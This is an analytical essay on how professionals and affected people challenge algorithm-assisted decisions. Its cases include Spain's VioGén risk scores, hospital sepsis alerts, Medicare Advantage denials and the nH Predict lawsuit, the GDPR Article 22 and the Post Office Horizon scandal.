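Eticas took this figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona, so it predates the form that police adopted in 2019. Later writers, including Sanz Gallardo (2026) in *AI that suggests solutions*, have tended to credit the audit instead. At one point the audit also restates the figure as 95% of *officers*, which would be a different finding, since a few officers could account for most of the changes. The figure is probably about right, because officials gave The New York Times a similar one in 2024, but it doesn't show how the current version performs.

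If officers can raise scores but not lower them, the share of scores left unchanged can overstate how often they agree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scores, officers think 50 are too low, 100 are too high and 850 are about right. If they raise the 50 low scores, the record will show 95% agreement, although they agreed with only 85% of the scores. Like any agreement rate, this figure also doesn't show whether the unchanged scores were right.

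Some of the reluctance may come from the extra work that a higher score creates. Moving a woman from low to medium risk cuts the interval between assessments from 60 days to 30 and obliges the police to do more to protect her. At the end of 2021, about 87% of the 69,469 active cases were in the two lowest levels. If officers had moved one in 100 of those up to medium, the number of cases at medium risk or above would have grown by about 7%. The system's designers had set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection, so an officer who raised many scores would soon have needed more officers than the force had.

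Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the score even more when the pandemic increased their workload, but found no data on how this affected the women's safety.

The most serious evidence against VioGén concerns women whose partners killed them after the police had assessed the risk. Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her in 2022, had a low score. The New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) reported 247 such killings since 2007 and a judicial review of 98 of them, in which 55 of the women (56%) had scores of low or negligible risk. Sanz Gallardo repeats a mistaken claim that the 55 were out of all 247, which would be 22%.

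Even so, the score had some value. If the two lowest levels held roughly 87% of women and 56% of the killings, women at the higher levels faced about five times the risk, despite getting more protection. The comparison is rough because the killings took place over many years and the 98 may not be typical. The killings also don't show how many scores an attentive officer would have raised. A reviewer would have to go back to each interview and check whether the officer had heard something that the form left out.

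The ministry told The New York Times that killings are too rare to predict accurately and that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women. The rarity of killings is a fair objection to judging a risk score by killings alone, and it applies to Eticas' statistical analysis, which used public records of about 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. Those records cannot show how often the system correctly identified danger and the police prevented an attack. Eticas used them because it had no access to VioGén's data, and the ministry had not taken up its offer of a free and confidential audit. The ministry's argument doesn't explain why officers so rarely changed the score.

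In 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2. According to Sanz Gallardo, the ministry abolished the lowest category, required officers to gather information about the woman's circumstances beyond the standard answers, and introduced personal protection plans and closer coordination between agencies. The plans were not entirely new, since Eticas had already described a version from 2019.

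Since the reform abolished the lowest category, a woman gets at least the measures for low risk even if the officer simply accepts the score. That may protect more people than urging officers to override, provided the police have the staff for it. The richer interviews could also give officers better grounds for raising a score. However, Sanz Gallardo presents these as the aims of the reform, and her 2026 article gives no new figure for how often officers change the result. It is still unclear whether the overhaul has made review more than a formality.

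### Fear of being blamed

A professional who overrides a system can take on blame that would have fallen partly on the system if she had followed it. Suppose a nurse is fairly sure that a sepsis alert is false. If she follows it and it is false, the patient has an unnecessary blood test and nobody asks questions. If she dismisses it and is wrong, the patient may die and the record will show that she ignored a warning. She may therefore follow alerts she doesn't believe, even when overriding them takes a single click.

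In 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told The Wall Street Journal about an alert indicating that a patient with leukaemia might have sepsis. She thought the alert was wrong because leukaemia can itself cause the abnormal blood counts that the software had detected. She took a blood sample anyway. Under the hospital's rules, she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she could have faced discipline if she had overridden it and been wrong.

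This is one nurse's account, but a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, reported in the same article, suggests others have had similar experiences. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's interest. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to. The union campaigns on the issue, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

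A market-research firm surveyed 202 nurses in August 2026 and found that 38% felt safe overriding AI. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly lie between 31% and 45%. A nurse may feel unsafe because she fears her manager, or because she doubts her own judgement and worries about the patient. Protection from discipline would help only with the first fear. For the second, she needs a colleague she can ask quickly.

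Nurses in New York and Pittsburgh won clauses on AI in their contracts in 2026. A contract can be stronger than a hospital's own policy, because the employer usually cannot rewrite it alone and the union can bring a grievance if the employer breaks it. How much it helps a nurse who doubts an alert depends on the wording. A promise to consult the union before introducing a new tool gives nurses influence over what the hospital buys, but it is little use to a nurse deciding whether to dismiss a warning. She needs a promise that the hospital will not punish an override made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken, because if only correct overrides are protected, she cannot know whether she is covered until the outcome is clear.

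Such a clause should also cover escalation and requests to stop the system. A nurse who reports a suspected fault may cause a delay or embarrass the managers who chose the software, and they could retaliate through her shifts or next appraisal without calling it discipline.

### The protection in EU platform law

European law already provides this kind of protection, though only for a narrow group. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates companies that organise work through apps and websites, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing services. Their software may allocate jobs, set pay or suspend a worker's account. Article 10 requires the companies to have enough staff to oversee these systems and evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers.

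Article 10 of the directive requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. It protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that have infringed a worker's rights, the company must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, changing the system or stopping its use. The article therefore connects all three levels of challenge, from correcting a single decision to escalating a problem to the company and shutting down the system.

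Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. An employer that wants to remove an awkward overseer will probably cite poor performance or a reorganisation, and the overseer will then need a way to prove the real reason. National rules on evidence and the burden of proof could therefore decide whether the protection works.

The directive does not generally cover the professionals in the earlier examples. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert works for a hospital, not a digital labour platform, and the alert concerns a patient rather than her colleagues' work. Still, the directive is a useful model for other sectors because it protects the act of overseeing, whether or not the software turned out to be wrong.

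### Whether easy overrides let in worse judgement

Making overrides easier could do harm if professionals use them to replace good recommendations with bad hunches. Evidence on risk scores in child protection makes this a serious worry. Supervisors in Northampton County who saw a score appear to have protected the most endangered children better, while the teams in Douglas County tended to look for faults in any score that contradicted them. Easy overrides could also let prejudice affect decisions if an officer finds some people's accounts less believable than others'.

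Making it laborious to reject a recommendation filters out some mistaken overrides. Suppose reviewers doubt 100 recommendations, 40 strongly and 60 weakly, and the strong doubts prove right 70% of the time and the weak ones 30%. If a long form discourages reviewers from acting on their weak doubts, it prevents 42 mistaken overrides but also 18 correct ones. This reduces total harm if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as a needless override, the form increases total harm, because the 18 missed corrections do as much harm as 90 needless overrides and the form prevents only 42.

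The calculation also assumes that the form deters only people with weak doubts. In practice, it may deter the busiest people but not stubborn people who have time to fill it in whenever they dislike a recommendation, so willingness to fill in the form is a poor test of judgement.

A deployer can do better by making overrides easy in the direction where mistakes do less harm. Officers using VioGén could raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. Under Allegheny County's milder version, a hotline worker could investigate a low-scoring report but needed a supervisor's approval to close one with a mandatory label. Both rules let professionals act on a worry but make it harder for them to dismiss a warning on their own. The rules will also lead to some needless investigations and protection, which burden families and take up staff time, so the deployer has to be reasonably sure which mistake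 is worse.

When wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding an AI recommendation are both serious mistakes, a quick second opinion is probably a better safeguard than a long form. In a disputed foster placement, for example, leaving a child in danger and wrongly separating a family can each do lasting harm. A colleague who looks at the evidence can support a well-founded override and question a hunch, which a form can't do. But the second opinion has to be independent. If the colleague sees the AI's recommendation first and trusts it as much as everyone else does, she may approve the original mistake.

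## How affected people challenge a decision

When a professional accepts a wrong recommendation, the only person left to object may be the patient, claimant or applicant it concerns.

### From notice to remedy

A challenge has seven steps, and people can drop out at any of them.

The affected person first needs to know that AI played a part. Someone who doesn't know can still appeal, but she will argue only about her own circumstances, not about whether the software had a fault that also affected other people. Britain's welfare department does not even tell its caseworkers which referrals came from its fraud model, so they could not tell a claimant who asked.

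A patient who wants to challenge a denial of treatment needs to know the reasons for it. If the only reason in the letter is that the treatment is "not medically necessary," she has nothing specific to rebut. People who trust the institution, or who have no doctor or adviser to interpret the letter, are probably the most likely to give up at this point.

People also need access to the data behind a decision, because the reason they are given can accurately describe a record that is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a loan applicant typically knows only the details she entered herself. The lender may also hold an outdated employment status, or the court record of somebody with the same name. An applicant who cannot see the file may not realise she has grounds to object.

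Filing an appeal takes time, health and some confidence of winning. Someone with a $350 bill who thinks she has a 20% chance of winning expects to gain $70, which may not be worth an afternoon of paperwork. If her real chance is 80%, the appeal is worth $280, but she has no easy way to find that out. Very ill people may be unable to file unless a relative or doctor does it for them.

Interim protection means that the payment or treatment continues during the appeal. Without it, people who cannot wait for the outcome may have to give up. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, his family disagreed with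 the insurer's decision to stop paying and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. A family without savings might have had to end the care, and a successful appeal months later could not have replaced the missed treatment.

A fresh review requires someone who examines the evidence again and can change the decision. When Cigna refused to cover a patient's vitamin D test, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and the patient won only after appealing to an outside reviewer. People who take the first rejection of their appeal as final do not reach an outside reviewer.

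The last step is the remedy. The institution may owe back payments, and it also has to correct its record, or the same error may affect the next application. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) advises people who win a challenge to treat implementing the change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Advice on how to qualify next time often does little to help someone show that the last decision was wrong. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, a first-time buyer. An automated system refuses her mortgage application because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the bank may have made a clerical error, used the wrong formula or relied on old data.

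Some invented figures show why Aisha might not notice. The bank's limit on the ratio of monthly debt payments to income is 43%. Its record gives her an income of $5,000 a month and debt payments of $2,400, a ratio of 48%. But she has paid off a car loan, so her payments are only $1,900 and her true ratio is 38%.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have reversed the result. The bank could truthfully tell Aisha that it would have approved her if she earned $5,600. She knows that she earns $5,000, so the explanation would seem right to her, and she would conclude that she needs a better-paid job. If the bank instead told her that it would approve any ratio below 43%, she could calculate her own and find the mistake.

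Both statements are true, and the bank can't reliably pick the one that would expose an error it doesn't know about. Huang and Grote prefer a simpler check. The bank would show applicants the record it holds and ask them to confirm it, which would immediately reveal the old car loan.

A counterfactual can also point to an error that did not harm the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which *x* measures an applicant's finances from 0 to 1 and the true probability of repayment equals *x*. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability exceeds 50%, but its faulty model estimates *2x* when *x* is below 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 therefore gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, though at 0.26 he would have got 52% and been approved. An accurate model would also have refused him, because his true probability of repayment is only 20%.

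The applicant may reasonably feel that such a small difference should not have decided the outcome. But the model was right to refuse him. Its mistake is to approve applicants at 0.26, where the true probability of repayment is only 26% and the lender should refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, even if two similar people deserve the same decision, the counterfactual shows only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere close to the applicant's case.

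A person affected by a decision can learn more about their own case from disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. If 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her, at least 30 are wrong about which decision her data justify, whichever answer is right.

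The split between the models shows that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices, which seems a good reason for a person to look at the case. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the right answer, the 30 approving models are the mistaken ones. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report such splits to applicants and to let them test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model.

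Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an applicant learns that the system would have offered her an interview if she were white and everything else were the same, she has strong grounds for demanding a review. But she may have to test combinations of characteristics, because a model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but offer her an interview if both were. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

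An employer with something to hide could disclose only harmless explanations, for example that another year of experience would have been enough. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants choose which questions to ask. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data.

Choosing good questions about a decision takes expertise. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could confirm that different answers would have got him an interview, but he would also need to show that his illness affected his answers and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could help show that it was irrelevant. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and professional knowledge should help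 people decide what to ask and which facts to bring. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test whether such help changes outcomes.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has unusually good data on how few people appeal. Medicare is the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and about 33 million people get it through private insurers under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. Almost all of them need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay.

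The health-policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). It found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

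Several smaller obstacles could produce an appeal rate this low. If 42% of people dropped out at each of the first four steps, from notice to filing, only about 11% would appeal. Some people also don't appeal because they accept the denial. The figures count only appeals, so they can't be used to determine where or why the others stopped.

In KFF's figures, 80.7% of appeals succeeded, but this does not establish what share of all denials were wrong, because people appealed only 11.5% of them. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *v* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the remaining denials that would have been reversed on appeal. The share of all denials that would be reversed on appeal is then *a·v + (1 − a)u*, which cannot be calculated because *u* is unknown.

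| Unappealed denials that would be reversed (*u*) | Share of all denials that would be reversed | Number of denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 0.38 million |
| 20% | 27.0% | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 53.5% | 2.2 million |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | 3.3 million |
| 100% | 97.8% | 4.0 million |

The true share could therefore lie between 9.3% and 97.8%. The width of this range is always *1 − a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so it does not depend on the reversal rate. At the insurer Kaiser, where people appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the appeals, the range runs from 0.8% to 99.2%.

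Common-sense arguments conflict about where in the range the answer lies. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than 80.7%. But the sickest patients may have strong cases and be the least able to appeal.

The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80% of appeals in every year. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen noticeably. The rate stayed high, which weakly suggests that many good cases remain among the unappealed denials, although the services and patients involved may also have changed. An independent review of a random sample of unappealed denials would provide much better evidence.

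A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In that case the insurer could have been right to refuse on the evidence it had, although the patient's treatment may still have been delayed. Even the lower bound of 9.3% may therefore overstate how many denials were careless or unjustified.

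Denial rates can also mislead because insurers receive different numbers of requests per member. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, the highest share among the large insurers, while Elevance denied 4.2%. But Elevance received about three requests per member and UnitedHealth about one, so each issued roughly 13 denials per 100 members. Centene had both many requests per member and a high denial rate, so it issued about 36 denials per 100 members. It reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed.

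A low appeal rate does not always lead to a high reversal rate. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, however, they appealed just 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of the appeals. The chance of winning evidently depends a great deal on the service and the insurer, so a patient can learn little about her own case from the national average alone.

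KFF's figures on prior authorization do not separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't. They also don't show which treatments insurers deny most often. The government is collecting more detailed data in a pilot this year and expects to require it from all plans in 2027.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over AI. His family and others sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool instead of doctors' judgement to cut off care. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the original claims as breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith.

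The complaint is the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If 0.2% of denials had been appealed, the share of wrong denials could lie anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Like the 80.7% figure for Medicare Advantage, the 90% figure is therefore not an error rate.

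The allegation about staff targets is more informative about how the tool affected decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On an average stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Whatever their formal authority to override the projection, staff with such a target could depart from it for one patient only if other cases offset the difference.

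UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for its Optum division as saying that the tool, nH Predict, does not make coverage determinations. The company says that nH Predict is a guide to help providers and families understand what care a patient may need, that coverage follows the government's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit".

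The reply could describe the written procedure accurately without showing how staff used the tool. If everyone comes to expect a patient to leave by the projected date, the projection can determine the coverage decision without formally being part of it. Showing that this happened would require evidence about instructions, targets and individual cases, and UnitedHealth holds most of that evidence.

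The plaintiffs have won access to much of this evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose projected savings on this kind of care, its internal AI board's reviews of the tool, and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations. Some of these records go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after.

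The court did not order UnitedHealth to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, because it was not persuaded that these were relevant to a claim for breach of contract. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how staff used the projections without being able to check whether the projections were accurate. Evidence of how staff used them fits the remaining contract claims, which the court had earlier let continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court dismissed several other claims at that stage because federal law overrode them.

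The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but other changes in policy or staffing could have contributed to the rise. The court has not decided whether nH Predict made or controlled any denial, and left that question for later in the case.

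In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Elkins expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after the complaint and five after Lokken's injury. The order gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, based on the rule that courts should not in effect change prices filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers object in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company could have raised this defence months earlier.

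A lawsuit on this timetable may compensate families and change how insurers behave, but it cannot protect a patient whose coverage ends next week and who needs an appeal decided within days.

### Legal rights to contest

European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions without having to show a breach of contract. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. Where an exception applies, the affected person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

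The word "solely" in Article 22 makes it difficult to apply to AI decision support, because a person formally makes the decision. Whether the article applies then depends largely on what counts as the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned credit scoring, the European Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly. If the score itself can be the decision, a lender does not necessarily escape Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal afterwards.

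Article 22 does not set out what evidence the person must receive. Researchers in explainable AI have mostly read it, together with the regulation's preamble, as promoting a right to an explanation that helps people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues refer in this connection to the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025. They argue that the right should extend further than the usual explanations:

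| What the person would get | Where they find support for it |
|---|---|
| The chance to submit facts the model ignored | The right to express a point of view |
| Her own data, so that she can correct them | The preamble's call to correct inaccurate data |
| A limited chance to test other inputs | The right to an explanation, read broadly |
| Notice that equally good models disagree about her | The same right, and the preamble's call for sound statistical methods |

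The first two have the clearer basis. The others depend on a generous reading, and Freiesleben and colleagues say only that people "arguably" have these rights. They also concede that training several models and answering individual queries would cost money and might expose trade secrets. They answer that an institution that cannot afford to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. This is persuasive for a mortgage or a benefit claim, where a mistake can make someone lose her home. It is less persuasive for small decisions, where a prompt review by a person might be cheaper and more useful than access to the model.

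The European and American approaches share a weakness, because both can require people to prove something that is hard to establish from outside the institution. An applicant using Article 22 may first have to show that no person really made the decision, and the plaintiffs in Minnesota have to show much the same about the physicians. The contract claim, unlike the GDPR right, also depends on what the institution promised, so an insurer could presumably weaken future claims of this kind by rewording its plan documents, unless a law requires a physician to make the denial.

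Even when people have a clear right to challenge decisions, judges cannot hear every dispute. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, note that courts lack the capacity, and that European laws on explanation and contestation, including the AI Act, give little guidance on how to build either into a system. Agencies and companies will therefore settle many of the details in their own complaints procedures, even though people are using those procedures to challenge their decisions.

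### What people want from a review

Research on automated decisions suggests that people value an explanation and a chance to object for different reasons. Schmude and colleagues summarise one study in which explanations made people feel better informed, while ways of contesting the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations alone did not lead participants to question the decision process as a whole, but in another study counterfactual explanations did, because they revealed inconsistencies in the system.

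People can feel fairly treated even when a wrong decision is left uncorrected, so an agency could improve its ratings with polite hearings that never change a result. Satisfaction measures are useful for finding out why people give up, but they need to be read alongside the number of decisions that reviews change.

Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design about a welfare-fraud model in France. The model estimates the likelihood of fraud in 13 million households, and the agency that uses it selects about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. The researchers asked the experts how to advise both the agency and a fictional claimant whom the model had flagged.

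The experts distinguished court action from channels such as complaints to the agency, and individual challenges from collective ones. They also warned that explaining or contesting a decision is not effective if the policy behind the system is flawed. For example, if the rules treat an innocent pattern of income as suspicious, a claimant can prove that her data are correct and still remain under investigation. These were specialists' views, and claimants who are short of money might care more about keeping their benefits during the review than about which channel they use.

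Collective challenges can help people who would have given up on their own. Lawyers or campaigners can pay for expert advice once and use it for thousands of people, and can notice a pattern that each person would mistake for bad luck. Pi and colleagues studied 43 real disputes over AI and found that affected individuals usually acted after a direct personal loss, while public-interest groups also took up harms spread across many people. In Britain, for example, student protests forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had assigned school-leaving grades.

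The institutions in these disputes resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting how people could complain, keeping the system's workings secret or making small concessions to gain time. Even regulators could not always enforce their decisions. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with European data protection fines, and it had no offices or assets in the EU that authorities could seize.

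Pi and colleagues chose well-documented and often prominent cases, so their study cannot show how often challenges succeed. People who complained once, got no answer and gave up would rarely appear in it. The study recommends documenting the harm early and basing the challenge on procedural rights instead of a purely technical dispute about the model, and this advice still seems sound. The patients suing UnitedHealth are in effect making a procedural argument, since they can win by showing that physicians did not make the decisions, without proving that nH Predict's estimates were wrong.

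## Who decides and who is held responsible

When a decision made with AI support goes wrong, several parties have usually contributed to the mistake. In radiology, for example, the vendor trained the model, the hospital chose the alert threshold, and a radiologist signed the report. The radiologist is the easiest to blame because only her name is on the report.

### Six roles in one hospital

Suppose a hospital buys triage software that checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain, marks suspicious areas and moves flagged scans to the front of the radiologists' queue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tool to show how a hospital can divide oversight among its staff. The table extends that example to include the vendor and the person who hears patients' appeals. The system owner is the senior doctor the hospital puts in charge of the tool. The times are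 illustrative.

| Role | May decide | Information | Time | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model works, and when to correct or withdraw it | Its own tests and fault reports from all its customers | Months before release, one day after a serious fault report | Faults in the model and misleading claims about its accuracy |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Whether to use the tool, for which patients and with how many staff | The vendor's evidence and a trial on the hospital's own scans | Several weeks before launch, then a yearly review | An unsuitable tool or too few staff |
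| System owner | Whether to suspend the tool for some or all scans | All overrides, known misses and software updates | One hour after a suspected fault | Leaving a suspected fault uninvestigated |
| Professional (the radiologist) | What to report on one scan, whatever the AI's output | The scan, the patient's notes, the AI's marks and its error rates | Ten minutes | A careless reading |
| Second reviewer (a senior radiologist) | Which view prevails when colleagues disagree | The scan and both views | 15 minutes | Her own judgement, and answering on time |
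| Appeal reviewer | Whether to change the finding and what the hospital owes the patient | The whole file, including the AI's output and the staff's actions | Three days if treatment depends on it, otherwise 30 | A fresh review and a remedy that the hospital carries out |

The last column applies the principle that a person should answer for an error to the extent that she could have noticed and prevented it with the information, time and authority she had. The EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the power to override and the intention to do the job properly. Only the intention depends mainly on her. If the vendor or employer has not provided the other three, they should answer for the errors she could not prevent.

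Suppose the software fails to flag a bleed, and the scan waits over three hours behind 40 others. The radiologist then reads it correctly in five minutes, but the patient already has brain damage. The radiologist's name is on the late report, although she did not control the order of the queue. The vendor should answer if its model misses more bleeds than the vendor claimed, and the hospital should answer for letting unflagged scans wait so long. If the scan had been first in the queue and the radiologist had signed the report without looking at the scan, the fault would be largely hers.

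Dividing responsibility can also leave nobody responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two official overseers would each leave problems to the other. One named person should therefore be responsible for each decision, even if several people can supply evidence for it.

### Three Mile Island

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person who takes the blame for a system's failure to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas blaming the person operating a system protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

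One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The pipes meant to supply replacement water were useless because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

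No indicator in the control room showed that those valves were closed. The operators also had no direct reading of an important water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

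Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that consider only their mistakes. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had kept the reactor running and told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The operators had the authority to switch off the pumps, but the control room gave them misleading information. Under the test of control, they should answer for any reliable warning they ignored, while the designers and managers should answer for the readings that misled them. Elish chose famous accidents, so her cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does.

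### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office blamed many people who, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, had made no mistakes. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. The subpostmasters who ran the branches used it to record sales and cash.

Suppose a subpostmaster has £8,000 in her till and the Horizon software wrongly calculates that she should have £10,000. She can count the cash again, but she cannot inspect the software. According to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*, subpostmasters had to repay shortfalls that did not exist, and many went to prison. Repayment also helped to hide the fault, because the accounts balanced once she had put in £2,000 of her own money.

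The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises his account of the scandal's "disastrous" effects on people and their families. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Some 236 went to prison. The inquiry heard that 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

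Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that it could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that many witnesses had suggested this, but that the chair had not said so before.

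The subpostmasters were held responsible for the shortfalls and paid for them, although they had the least power to find the cause. Each saw only her own accounts, much as a nurse who dismisses three false alerts sees only a small part of the effects of a faulty update. The Post Office could compare thousands of branches and ask Fujitsu to investigate, but admitting a fault would have undermined its prosecutions.

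Putting this right has taken far longer than blaming the users did. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the government has quashed 611 convictions under a special 2024 law. Claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Fujitsu had admitted a "moral obligation" to contribute but had yet to pay anything towards redress. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

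A user might find it even harder to prove a fault in an AI system. If an accounting program calculates the wrong balance, it contains an error that an engineer can in principle find. But a model that misses 10% of brain bleeds may be working as its developers expected, so one missed bleed doesn't prove that anything is broken. Showing a fault would take the error rate across many patients, which the vendor and hospital can measure but the radiologist usually can't.

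### How mock jurors judge radiologists

To test how people assign blame when a radiologist and an AI disagree, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two imaginary lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

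The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. One group read nothing about it. The others learned that the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and some also learned its error rate.

A second experiment, published in March 2026, reused the brain-bleed case with 282 people. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist decided there was no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with it. The table combines the brain-bleed results with the exact counts in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

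| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
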